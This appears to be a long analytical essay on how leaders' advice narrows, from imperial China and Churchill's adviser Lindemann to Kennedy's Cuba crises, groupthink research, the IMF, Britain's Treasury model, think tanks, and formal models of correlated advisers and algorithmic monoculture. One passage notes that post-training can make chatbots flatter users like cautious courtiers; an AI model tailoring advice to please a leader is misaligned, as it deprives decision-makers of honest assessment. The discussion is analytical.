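A minister could also control the critics by choosing them. In *Heard on the Wind*, Guy (2021) describes how a low-ranking astronomer, Dong Han, urged the Kangxi emperor in 1687 to open the way for criticism from below. Mingzhu, the most powerful minister, replied that the way had never been closed, since the emperor met his senior officials every day. The emperor was not convinced. That autumn he let it be known that censors, the officials who investigated other officials, could bring accusations based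 on hearsay. One of them, Guo Xiu, soon accused Mingzhu of altering the emperor's orders, taking bribes for appointments, and controlling who became a censor and which cases each censor handled. In one anecdote, the emperor asked his calligraphy tutor why nobody had told him about Mingzhu, and the tutor replied, "Who wants to die?" Guy acknowledges that this may have been an exaggeration. He also shows that the same emperor had complained about hearsay accusations in 1679, when he wanted the censors to keep quiet.

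### Lindemann and Tizard

The best-known modern story about a single adviser comes from *Science and Government* (1961) by C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had been a scientist and civil servant. In Snow's account, the Air Ministry set up a committee in 1935 under the chemist Henry Tizard to find a defense against bombers, and the committee backed radar. Winston Churchill, then out of office, helped his friend Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, get a seat on it. Lindemann wanted more effort on other devices, such as infrared detection and mines hung from parachutes in the path of enemy aircraft. The quarrels became so bad that two members, A. V. Hill and Patrick Blackett, resigned in 1936, and the ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, he brought Lindemann with him, and Tizard soon lost most of his influence.

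In March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a short paper on bombing German cities. Using studies of raids on British towns, he estimated that a ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would drop about 40 tons in its working life, so each one would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 heavy bombers by mid-1943. If only half of their bombs fell on the built-up parts of the 58 largest German towns, at least 20 million people (5,000 × 4,000) would lose their homes, roughly a third of the German population. Snow reports that Tizard thought the estimate of destroyed houses was five times too high, Blackett thought six times, and a survey after the war found that it had been ten times too high. Snow used the affair to illustrate "court politics", in which someone gets his way through one person who holds a great deal of power.

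Later historians corrected much of this. The Air Ministry had ordered attacks on the morale of German civilians in February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann wrote, so his paper defended an existing policy. In *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany* (1961), the official historians Charles Webster and Noble Frankland still considered the paper important because the bombing campaign was in trouble and needed support. Tizard did not oppose bombing cities on principle, but he argued that the planned force was too small to be decisive by mid-1943, and he wanted more aircraft for the war at sea.

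Lindemann also brought Churchill news that the air force disliked. In 1941 he had a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, study photographs taken during night raids. Of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. A year earlier a young intelligence officer, R. V. Jones, had concluded that German bombers were following radio beams. Tizard was doubtful, but Jones persuaded Lindemann, who took the idea to Churchill. The theory was correct, and although it was surprising and came from a junior official, it reached Churchill quickly because Lindemann was his favorite.

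The more serious narrowing in 1942 came from what Lindemann's paper left out. Lindemann told Churchill that losing one's home was most damaging to morale. But Solly Zuckerman, who helped run the underlying study of raids on Hull and Birmingham, pointed out in *From Apes to Warlords* (1978) that it found no breakdown of morale in either town. Tizard could check the multiplication because it was on the page, but someone who read only the summary could not know that the study supported the opposite conclusion. A minister who reads only a chatbot's summary of a report is in the same position.

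### Roosevelt's rivals and Kennedy's two crises

Franklin Roosevelt avoided depending on one adviser by setting his advisers against each other. In *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958), Arthur Schlesinger Jr. describes how Roosevelt left the limits of their authority unclear and gave rivals overlapping jobs. Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins each ran a large public works agency. Ickes favored big projects that he had checked carefully, while Hopkins wanted to put as many unemployed people to work as quickly as possible. Their fights over money and authority kept bringing the choice between the two policies back to Roosevelt. Richard Neustadt adds in *Presidential Power* (1960) that Roosevelt checked what his staff told him against private sources. An aide might spend days investigating a matter, only to discover that the president already knew what the aide had found, along with something the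 aide had missed.

This took a lot of time and caused much bad temper, and it suited a president who enjoyed gossip and detail. Roosevelt also abandoned it when he liked. In 1937 he and his attorney general prepared a plan to add justices to the Supreme Court in near secrecy, without consulting their own party's leaders in Congress. The plan failed in the Senate.

John F. Kennedy's presidency allows a closer comparison, because he faced two crises over Cuba eighteen months apart with many of the same advisers. In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces killed more than a hundred of them and captured most of the rest within days. The officials who had planned the landing also judged its chances, and they didn't consult the CIA's intelligence analysts. If it failed, the exiles were to escape to mountains that turned out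 to be some 80 miles away, beyond a swamp. Schlesinger, by then a White House aide, opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings, and the president's brother Robert told him to stop pressing the point. Senator William Fulbright spoke against it in front of the group, but they never properly debated his objections.

When American planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy was at first inclined to bomb them. He kept the discovery secret for almost a week while a group of advisers argued. He stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would speak more freely. The advisers split into teams, wrote out the cases for an air strike and for a naval blockade, and criticized each other's papers. Kennedy chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

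President Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings complicate the second case. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, shows in *Averting "The Final Failure"* (2003) that Robert Kennedy was more aggressive than his memoir suggests. On the last weekend, the president was more willing than most of his advisers to trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. He settled the matter with a smaller group, which sent his brother to promise the trade privately without the other advisers' knowledge. The wide debate helped produce the blockade, but the agreement that ended the crisis owed much to the president's decisions to override the majority and then consult fewer advisers.

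### Groupthink and the tests of it

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis built a theory from cases like these. He used the word groupthink for what happens when the members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing their options realistically. He expected it when such a group is under stress and cut off from outsiders, with a leader who pushes his own solution and no regular method for examining alternatives. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and press dissenters to fall in line. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and protect the leader from unwelcome information, as Robert Kennedy did when he spoke to Schlesinger. Such a group considers few options and rarely reconsiders one it has dropped.

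In an early experiment in 1977, the psychologist Matie Flowers gave small teams of students a problem to solve. Some leaders announced their own solution at the start, and others invited everyone's ideas first. Teams with the more open leaders proposed more solutions, a measure close to the range of options, and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no clear difference, although Janis had put the closeness of the group at the center of his theory.

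The results of historical tests were similarly mixed. In 1979 Philip Tetlock compared public statements by leaders in Janis's good and bad cases. In the bad cases the leaders reasoned more simply and praised their own side more. The theory also predicted that they would be harsher about their opponents, but they were not. In 1992 Tetlock and several colleagues had readers describe the decision-making groups from historians' accounts. The descriptions mostly matched Janis's judgments of which groups had shown groupthink. Faults in leadership and procedure predicted groupthink, but closeness and stress did not. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth had studied 19 international crises and reported in 1987 that worse procedures went with worse outcomes. But a historian who knows that a decision ended badly is likely to look harder for mistakes in how the leaders made it, so some of that correlation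 may come from hindsight in the historical accounts.

Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller concluded in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that research gave little support to Janis's groupthink theory as a whole, and complained that it relied too heavily on famous disasters. In 1998, Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using newly released records. He argued that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had been thinking hard about their own political survival, a different concern from wanting to get along with colleagues. The part of the theory that has held up best is the fairly modest claim that leaders who announce their preference first, and groups without a procedure for examining alternatives, tend to consider fewer options.

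The choice of cases weakens nearly all of this evidence, including the older stories. Suppose leaders make three quarters of their decisions on narrow advice, and that narrow advice does no harm. Three quarters of the disasters will still follow narrow advice, and a historian who studies only disasters will wrongly conclude that narrow advice caused them. Judging the danger also requires studying decisions that went well, but few people record those, such as when a minister consults only one engineer about a bridge and the bridge stands.

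### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy as a remedy in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). Advisers with opposed views each argue their case before the leader, under a neutral manager whom George called the custodian. He didn't think disagreement among officials would be enough. They might settle their differences in private and bring the president a single recommendation, or they might argue about two options while a third had no supporter. A president might depend on one channel of information, or only a plan's supporters might have tested its assumptions, as happened before the Bay of Pigs.

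George required three conditions. First, no side should be much weaker than the others in influence, expertise, information, analytical staff or bargaining skill. Second, the president or a senior aide must watch over the process and correct it. Third, there must be enough time for real debate. This custodian of the process strengthens weak advocates, brings in new ones for unpopular options, and arranges independent checks. He shouldn't also push a policy of his own, because the advocates would then have no reason to trust him.

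I. M. Destler replied in the same journal with a comment on the plan's "limits and costs". He doubted that an aide so close to the president would stay neutral, and he thought the system could take up a president's time and weaken his control. The first objection was easy to believe in 1972, when Henry Kissinger managed the flow of foreign policy papers to Richard Nixon and was also his most influential adviser on the subject. George accepted that his system had drawbacks and would not suit every president or every decision. Open argument takes time, invites leaks, and may leave the losers reluctant to carry out the result. Formal models can also be used to study whether opposed advocates inform a leader better than one impartial expert.

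Having an official dissenter takes less effort, but the dissent can become a ritual. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely argued against escalating the war in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked in the same administration, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that the White House came to treat Ball as its in-house devil's advocate. Ball could feel he had done his duty, and his colleagues could feel they had heard the other side. They had also learned to expect his objections, much as Tang emperors expected the memorial about hunting.

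### What an AI adviser has in common with a courtier

Advice in these cases repeatedly narrowed for three reasons: somebody controlled access to the ruler, advisers were afraid to disagree, and rulers chose the people they wanted to hear. An AI adviser changes the first the most. A chief minister cannot easily keep a president from using the chatbot on his phone, so a president who wants the case against his own staff's plan can get it at any hour. Control moves to the company that trains the model and to whoever writes the standing instructions for the government's version. They can leave an idea out without turning anyone away, so there may be nobody to complain about the omission.

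Post-training rewards answers that people like, which can make a chatbot act much like a cautious courtier, even though it has no career or family to fear for. Han Fei's advice that a leader who wants an honest assessment should keep his own preference out of the question therefore still works fairly well. This is easier with a chatbot than it was at court, where attendants could watch the ruler's face, but if the system draws on past conversations, those may already reveal his preference.

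AI probably worsens the problem of leaders choosing which advice they hear. Getting rid of a human critic usually has consequences. When Hill and Blackett resigned, the Air Ministry had to rebuild its committee, and Schlesinger's memos stayed in the files for historians to find. A leader who dislikes a chatbot's objection can restart the chatbot and ask again, as the reporter in Seoul did, without causing a resignation and perhaps without leaving a record of the objection.

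AI could also help with two of George's conditions. A small ministry without economists could use a model to prepare a case that stands up to the finance ministry's, and both ministries could prepare their cases in an afternoon. That would be an advantage over the Bay of Pigs deliberations, where the skeptics had neither the information nor the staff to write a rival plan. The advantage would be much smaller if every ministry used the same model and all their papers left out the same option. The custodian would then have to notice the gap and assign a person or an AI system to argue for the missing option.

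## Comparative evidence from think tanks, lenders and government models

An aide can argue for a missing option at short notice only if somebody has already worked it out. Universities, think tanks, party offices and government departments do most of that work years earlier, when no leader is interested. If AI advisers drew readers or money away from these institutions, leaders would eventually have fewer ideas to choose from, and might not notice for years.

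### How proposals wait for their moment

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that proposals rarely began as answers to the problem of the day. Specialists circulated them for years, criticizing and combining them. The proposals that lasted usually looked workable, suited the specialists' values and seemed likely to win approval from budget officials and voters. When a crisis or an election opened what Kingdon called a policy window, advocates presented an existing proposal as the solution. These windows closed quickly, so an idea usually had to be prepared beforehand to have a chance of adoption.

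*Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall 1993) describes how British officials did much the same in the 1970s. The government used to plan spending by volume, setting the quantity of services or buildings regardless of what they ended up costing. Before Labour took office in 1974, civil servants had devised "cash limits", which fixed each department's budget in pounds. In 1974–75 public spending rose by £4.9 billion more than the published plans and later announcements could explain. The chancellor then adopted the cash limits that officials already had ready.

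Keeping an unpopular proposal ready for use takes people as well as text. Somebody has to update the costs, answer new objections and know whom to call when politicians become willing to consider it. A language model's training text includes many old pamphlets that officials have forgotten, and the model can help update costs and answer objections, but only after a user thinks of asking about the proposal.

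### Why more think tanks may not mean more ideas

Countries organize policy research differently. Campbell and Pedersen (2014), in *The National Origins of Policy Ideas*, compared the United States, France, Germany and Denmark. They call a country's policy research organizations, and the institutions that govern them, its "knowledge regime". The organizations include scholarly institutes, advocacy institutes, party bodies and state research offices. In the United States they mostly compete along party lines, while in Denmark they cooperate and look for consensus. Rozbicka (2015), in *Policy ideas through the prism of knowledge regimes and framing*, considers the book's largest contribution its suggestion that private money influences policy research more in the United States than in Europe, especially France.

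The four systems have grown somewhat more alike since the 1970s, but national institutions still shaped how each one changed. This is mild evidence that one influence acting on every country need not produce the same advice everywhere. *Policy ideas, knowledge regimes and comparative political economy*, a related article on three of the countries, adds that people often try to rebuild their knowledge regime when they think it has stopped being useful, though they don't always succeed.

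It is unclear which arrangement gives leaders the wider range of options. Competition among American institutes keeps their proposals far apart, but a president may listen only to those on his own side and get something like the one-sided briefing on rents. In Denmark the sides work together, but they may drop whatever divides them too sharply. Campbell and Pedersen found it extremely hard to determine which organizations had any influence, and the organizations themselves offered only weak evidence, such as invitations to brief policymakers.

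Counting think tanks also overstates their variety if they depend on the same donors. On Think Tanks' *Why are think tanks so wrong about think tanks?* reports that 35% of the think tanks surveyed in Asia, Africa and Latin America felt substantial effects after the United States cut the budget of its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. A funder that large can influence which subjects researchers study even if it never interferes with their conclusions. Outsiders often can't tell how much American think tanks' donors overlap. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) cites a Quincy Institute study in which 18 of the top 50 disclosed nothing about their funding.

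On Think Tanks surveyed 333 think tanks in 102 countries for *Trust in Evidence* (2025), and 36% said that political polarization strongly affected their work, up from 24% a year earlier. In North and South America, the figure was 52%. Polarization disrupts collaboration as well as funding, so a country could gain think tanks on both sides while fewer researchers test their ideas on people who disagree with them.

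### The Washington Consensus

Many governments were taking advice from the same few outsiders long before chatbots existed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries running short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends mainly for development. Both are based in Washington and attach conditions to their loans. In 1989 the economist John Williamson listed ten policies that he thought officials in Washington agreed Latin America needed, including smaller budget deficits, freer trade, privatization and deregulation. He called the list the Washington Consensus. People soon used the name for free-market advice in general, including policies he had deliberately left out, such as the free movement of capital.

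Policies around the world did move in this direction. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, measured how much countries differed in privatization and in openness to foreign capital during the 1980s and 1990s by dividing the standard deviation, a measure of spread, by the average. Both ratios fell substantially. But this ratio also falls when every country's score rises by the same amount. If three countries score 1, 2 and 3 for openness and later score 4, 5 and 6, the ratio drops from about 0.41 to 0.16, although the gaps between them haven't changed. The figures are therefore better evidence that countries moved in a common direction than that they became more alike. There were also regional exceptions. The Middle East and North Africa liberalized little, and South Asia kept its financial systems relatively closed.

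The lenders were only one possible cause. Simmons and colleagues distinguish four ways one country's policy can spread to another: coercion, competition for investment and markets, learning from results, and emulation of admired countries. They count a monopoly on information or expertise as a possible tool of coercion, alongside military and economic pressure. A chatbot can't withhold a loan, so an AI adviser would probably spread policies mostly through learning and emulation. In a ministry without its own economists, though, it could come close to a monopoly on expertise. Simmons and colleagues also cite James Vreeland's argument that governments often accept IMF loans because they want somebody else to impose the conditions. A leader could similarly use a chatbot's answer to deflect responsibility for a decision.

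Loan documents record in unusual detail what the IMF asked for. Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016), in *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, extracted 55,465 conditions for 131 countries from 4,590 of these documents. In its early decades the IMF mostly set targets, such as a smaller deficit, and left each government to choose between raising taxes and cutting spending. From the 1980s it added "structural" conditions, which specify the means, such as selling a state company. Borrowers faced an average of about 16 structural conditions a year in 1998–99 and about 12 in 2014. Between 1990 and 2004, more than 80% of programs included conditions on opening up trade or finance. Kentikelenis and colleagues acknowledge that counting conditions treats a minor reform and a huge privatization alike, and they don't examine whether governments wanted these policies anyway.

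The distinction between targets and means applies to AI too. A finance minister who asks a chatbot how to reduce the deficit is asking about means, which the IMF originally left to the government.

The IMF did come to accept some controls on capital flows, and Kentikelenis and colleagues found no condition advocating free capital movement in the last decade of their data. A shared adviser can correct a mistake for all its clients at once, but until it does, they all share the mistake. The IMF also exaggerated how much it had changed. Its head, Christine Lagarde, said of structural adjustment, "We don't do that any more", in the year its programs included more non-binding structural conditions than in any other year studied. Governments that want to know whether an AI company has made its model more balanced should likewise examine the model's answers rather than the company's announcements.

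Some countries largely went their own way. China had a single one-year IMF program with 28 conditions, whereas Mauritania was under programs for 25 of the 30 years and accumulated 1,058. China kept a large state sector and tight controls on capital, and grew faster than nearly every country that took the standard advice, though nobody can know how it would have done otherwise. China still consulted foreign advisers. In 1985 the World Bank helped organize a conference on a Yangtze riverboat, where Chinese officials and economists questioned foreign experts as different as János Kornai, a Hungarian critic of central planning, and James Tobin, an American Keynesian. On that occasion an outside lender widened China's range of options, and Chinese officials had enough expertise and independence to choose among them.

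Malaysia refused an IMF program during the Asian financial crisis and imposed capital controls in September 1998. In *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* (2001), Ethan Kaplan and Dani Rodrik concluded that Malaysia recovered faster than its neighbors had at a similar stage under IMF programs. Skeptics reply that the panic across Asia was already ending when the controls began. The comparison with its neighbors was possible only because Malaysia had chosen a different policy.

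The IMF's own evaluators found a lack of variety inside the institution. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011) blames groupthink, among other causes, for the IMF's failure to warn about the risks building up between 2004 and 2007, and describes a culture that discouraged contrarian views. The economists had similar backgrounds, as VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* notes, so adding more of them didn't necessarily add another view. The office's later report, *Research at the IMF* (2013), covers work from 1999 to 2008 and found that more than half of the staff felt pressure to align their conclusions with IMF positions. About half of the national authorities thought the research was "message driven", and in some papers the recommendations did not follow from the results.

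Many authorities also complained that papers about their countries used unsuitable methods and showed little knowledge of local institutions. AI models had similar trouble with local Romanian politics in Lucau and Voicu's test. The Independent Evaluation Office found that most authorities had little use for the IMF's generic regional reports, but African authorities were an exception. This may be because some of them had fewer analysts of their own, which would fit the expectation that AI helps most where staffs are smallest.

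Advisers with similar origins can come to disagree. The World Bank and UN agencies increasingly support social protection for everyone, while the IMF continues to favor payments targeted at the poor, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026). The Bretton Woods Project campaigns against many IMF policies, but here it reports the findings of the IMF's own evaluators. A poor country that consults both the World Bank and the IMF will now get conflicting advice on this subject.

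### Opening the Treasury's model

The British Treasury's macroeconomic model is a closer precedent for relying on one system inside a government. It consists of equations, estimated from past data, that link quantities such as taxes, prices and jobs. The user enters assumptions, such as a tax cut and an oil price, and gets a forecast of unemployment and inflation. If the equations leave out the way a policy is supposed to work, the policy will look useless in the forecast.

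For most of the postwar period, Treasury officials controlled the chancellor's economic advice and the forecasts behind it. Their model reflected Keynesian economics, in which the government steadies the economy by adjusting taxes and spending. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which this approach could not readily explain, and several forecasts went badly wrong. Forecasters outside the government made similar mistakes. In February 1973 the National Institute of Economic and Social Research expected prices to rise by 6% over six quarters, but they rose by more than 16%. That comparison comes from the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a think tank that had promoted monetarism, the rival theory that inflation comes mainly from growth in the money supply.

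Parliament then forced the Treasury to share its model. *Industry Act 1975, Schedule 5* (1975) required the Treasury to keep a model on a computer and let the public use it, for a reasonable fee, to make forecasts from their own assumptions. The Treasury also had to publish forecasts at least twice a year and analyze the errors that would have remained even if its assumptions had been correct. This analysis is useful because it separates faults in the equations from bad assumptions about, for example, oil prices.

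Outsiders gained access to the Treasury's model slowly. The Treasury had put a manual in the House of Commons Library in December 1974, according to Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament, so the model was not quite as secret as Hall suggests. But in April 1976 the department was still negotiating with computer companies, according to a minister's answer (Hansard, 1976). By January 1978, five commercial computer bureaus and three university centers had the programs, and anyone could buy a technical manual for £1.50 (Hansard, 1978). Users had to supply their own data about the future.

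The model also lacked an adequate monetary sector, the part monetarists needed most. In October 1975 Edmund Dell, a Treasury minister, told Parliament that an adequate forecasting model of that sector was not yet available (Hansard (1975)). An outsider could change the tax rate or the oil price but had no good way to use the model to test whether the money supply was driving inflation. Governments could repeat this mistake with AI if they let outsiders prompt an official chatbot that has learned very little about a rival theory.

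By the mid-1970s Britain already had four large rival economic models, at the Treasury, the Bank of England, the National Institute and the London Business School, plus two modeling projects at Cambridge, according to the Bank of England's *Economic models and policy making*. Public money paid for most of this work. But British economists were still overwhelmingly Keynesian in 1979, so the competing forecasts gave ministers a fairly narrow choice of theory.

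Hall argues that politicians and journalists, rather than most experts, brought about the turn to monetarism. Margaret Thatcher and Keith Joseph took up a theory that already had substantial support among American economists, and influential newspaper writers promoted it. Financial markets pushed the Labour government in the same direction. New research institutes and brokers' research departments, helped by the release of the Treasury's model, made economic policy a subject of public debate. A group of Cambridge forecasters offered the main alternative to monetarism but lost credibility when its predictions failed in 1975–76. Terry Burns, a forecaster at the London Business School, became Thatcher's chief economic adviser in 1980.

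The 1975 law deserves only limited credit, because Thatcher and Joseph had founded a think tank for promoting free-market ideas in 1974, before members of the public could run the Treasury's model. Opening the model probably weakened the Treasury's authority and helped critics argue on its terms, but it was not the source of the idea that prevailed.

Hall's comparison of two Conservative governments shows why a worked-out rival theory matters to a leader. Edward Heath won the 1970 election promising lower taxes and a smaller role for the state. He reversed course when unemployment rose, because the only economic theory he had to fall back on was Keynesian, and its remedy for unemployment was government spending. Thatcher faced similar pressure in 1980–81 and held to her policy, partly because monetarism gave her a real alternative and arguments to defend it. But her policies caused many people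 serious hardship, so a leader who has a rival theory won't necessarily make better decisions.

Later scholars have modified Hall's account. Pemberton and Oliver, in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, argue that battles among officials can matter as much as political ones. If so, the AI that civil servants consult could be as important as the one the prime minister uses. Carstensen and Matthijs, in *Of paradigms and power*, think dominant theories are more flexible than Hall believed. They note that free-market economics adapted to the financial crisis of 2007–08 and largely survived.

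Publishing a language model would reveal less than publishing an economic one. The OBR, Britain's independent budget forecaster, now publishes the code of the official economic model in a file of about 32 kilobytes, and an economist can read the equations to see what they leave out. Anyone can download Meta's Llama, but nobody can tell which policies it leaves out by reading its billions of numbers, so researchers have to ask it many questions and compare the answers.

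### Think tanks since the arrival of chatbots

Most think tanks now use AI. The share in On Think Tanks' surveys rose from 67% in 2025 to 84% in 2026, although the two surveys may not have reached the same organizations. According to On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026), they commonly use it for writing, notes, transcription and research support. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026) finds that analysts at British think tanks welcome the tools but fear that careless use will lead to worse policy proposals. Rival institutes that outline their papers with the same model may end up with similar proposals, but the surveys do not compare what institutes publish.

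Dan Baer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank with nearly 300 researchers, expects AI to push think tanks towards more original work. In *Mission over Model*, Baer (2026) divides Carnegie's past output into a small amount of new research, more synthesis of existing research, and even more commentary and explanation. He expects AI to replace much of the last two, because a policymaker who wants an introduction to the Balkans can now get one from a chatbot. Carnegie might then publish less overall but more original work.

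That would be good for the range of options, but funders may not pay for it. Baer has seen early signs that funders expect AI to make researchers more productive, which could mean more reports rather than better ones. He also points out that most researchers become experts by writing, so an institute that stops producing introductions may need another way to train the people who will later have new ideas. Baer presents all this as intuition, and he has an obvious interest in think tanks continuing to matter.

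Chatbots could also leave think tanks with fewer readers. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. Pew studied searches in general, not just those for policy research, but a think tank that reports its website visits to donors has reason to worry. It also has reason to write with AI systems in mind. In *GEO* (2024), Aggarwal and colleagues found that changes such as adding statistics and quotations could make a source up to 40% more visible in AI-generated answers. If think tanks adopt such methods, those with money for marketing may gain at the expense of those with unusual ideas, though a small institute could also reach a minister who would never have opened its website.

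There is little evidence that AI is already reducing human advisers' income or access to leaders. Center for Global Development's *The “Triple Threat” Facing Think Tanks* lists AI alongside changes in funding and polarization, but the losses recorded in surveys have clearer causes. In Ecuador, 75% of think tanks call financial restrictions their main obstacle, after the USAID cuts. Across the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents cite political difficulties as a major concern. Still, 42% expect their own income to grow, even though 45% expect funding to get worse worldwide. That optimism may be partly misleading, because institutes that close stop answering surveys. And 40% have less than three months of reserves, so if AI does start to reduce their income, many could close before anyone establishes the cause.

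## Formal models of shared advice

Researchers can't isolate the effect of shared advice by comparing past governments, because those governments differed in so many other ways. Mathematical models avoid this problem by leaving out nearly everything else. Their results depend on their assumptions, but researchers can use them to calculate how much a leader gains from consulting five advisers who tend to make the same mistakes or miss the same ideas.

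### How much five opinions are worth

Suppose five economists each estimate the cost of a housing program, each is typically off by £1 billion, and the minister takes the average. If the economists err independently, their mistakes partly cancel, and the average is typically off by about £450 million. If all five copy the same wrong figure for land prices, averaging does not reduce the error from that figure.

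Most real panels fall somewhere between these cases. Statisticians describe them with r, the correlation between two advisers' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. With n advisers, the expected squared error of the average is r + (1 − r)/n times that of one adviser. For m independent advisers it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

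n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five advisers and r = 0.6, the effective number of advisers is 5/3.4, or about 1.5, and the minister's average is typically off by about £825 million. The formula comes from survey research in the 1960s, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies it to panels of AI judges and notes that the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

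| Correlation r | 5 advisers | 20 advisers | Unlimited advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula treats all advisers as equally accurate and uses one correlation for every pair. If three of the five economists take their figure from the same chatbot and the other two work alone, the average correlation over the ten pairs is 0.3 and the effective number is about 2.3. A minister who knows about the chatbot can count its figure once and have three independent estimates, which is a practical reason to make advisers say where their numbers come from. The correlation can also be negative. If two advisers' errors tend to run in opposite directions, with r = −0.5, the effective number is four.

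### When everyone agrees

Shared errors also make agreement less informative. Suppose a minister asks five advisers whether a rent cap will reduce the number of rental homes, and each adviser is right 70% of the time on such questions. If they judge independently, all five are right about 17% of the time (0.7^5) and all five are wrong about 0.2% of the time. A unanimous answer is therefore right in nearly 99% of cases.

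Now suppose that the five advisers share a single judgment 60% of the time and judge independently otherwise, which gives a correlation of exactly 0.6. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses this simple model for teams of AI agents. All five advisers now agree about two thirds of the time, but when they do, they are right only 73% of the time, which is hardly better than one adviser alone.

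Taking a majority vote among more advisers doesn't eliminate the errors they share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of errors that remains however many models vote. If each model is wrong 30% of the time and the underlying causes of their errors correlate at 0.6, the majority will be wrong about 25% of the time even with an unlimited number of models.

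Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, is more encouraging about independent advisers. If each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of advisers grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, add that a larger panel also looks more divided. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. A leader who finds the dissent confusing may prefer a panel that always agrees, and so choose one whose members all make the same errors.

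### Whether anyone mentions the best policy

Averaging advisers' judgments or taking a vote helps a leader only after someone has proposed the options. A policy becomes an option if even one adviser raises it, so a good idea is left out only if every adviser misses it.

Suppose each of five advisers has a 30% chance of raising the best policy. If they think independently, the chance that at least one raises it is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). If they think identically, the chance is 30%. If they think identically 60% of the time and independently otherwise, the chance is 51% (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.83), about the same as for two independent advisers. The effective number of 1.5 doesn't apply here because it measures the accuracy of an average.

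When leaders of different countries share an adviser, they either all hear the best policy or all miss it. Suppose twenty leaders each have one adviser with a 30% chance of recommending the best policy. On average, six leaders will hear it, whether their advisers are independent or identical. But if the advisers are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one leader hears it, and the others can copy the policy if it works. With identical advisers, there is a 70% chance that no leader hears it, which leaves the others no success to copy.

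A leader who hears the right answer must still recognize it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model.

### How a better tool can hurt everyone who uses it

In these examples, a more accurate adviser always helps. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found an exception in which everyone has good reason to adopt a more accurate tool but ends up worse off when they all do.

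In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with some error, using either its own human evaluators or a more accurate algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

In a small example of the trap, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Under one of the error models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, a firm's own evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

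| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 2.242 | 2.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.282 | 2.239 |

A firm gets a better hire with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 2.239, less than the 2.242 they would have got if both had kept their own evaluators. This outcome resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver down.

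Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. The first, "preference for the first position", is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. A firm that hires second then gains from having its own independent ranking, because with a shared one it has to take the second name. The second condition, "preference for weaker competition", is that the best remaining candidate is better, on average, when the rival chose with a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them worse off in total. The algorithm has to be accurate enough that neither firm will do without it, but not so accurate that it makes up for the lost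 independence.

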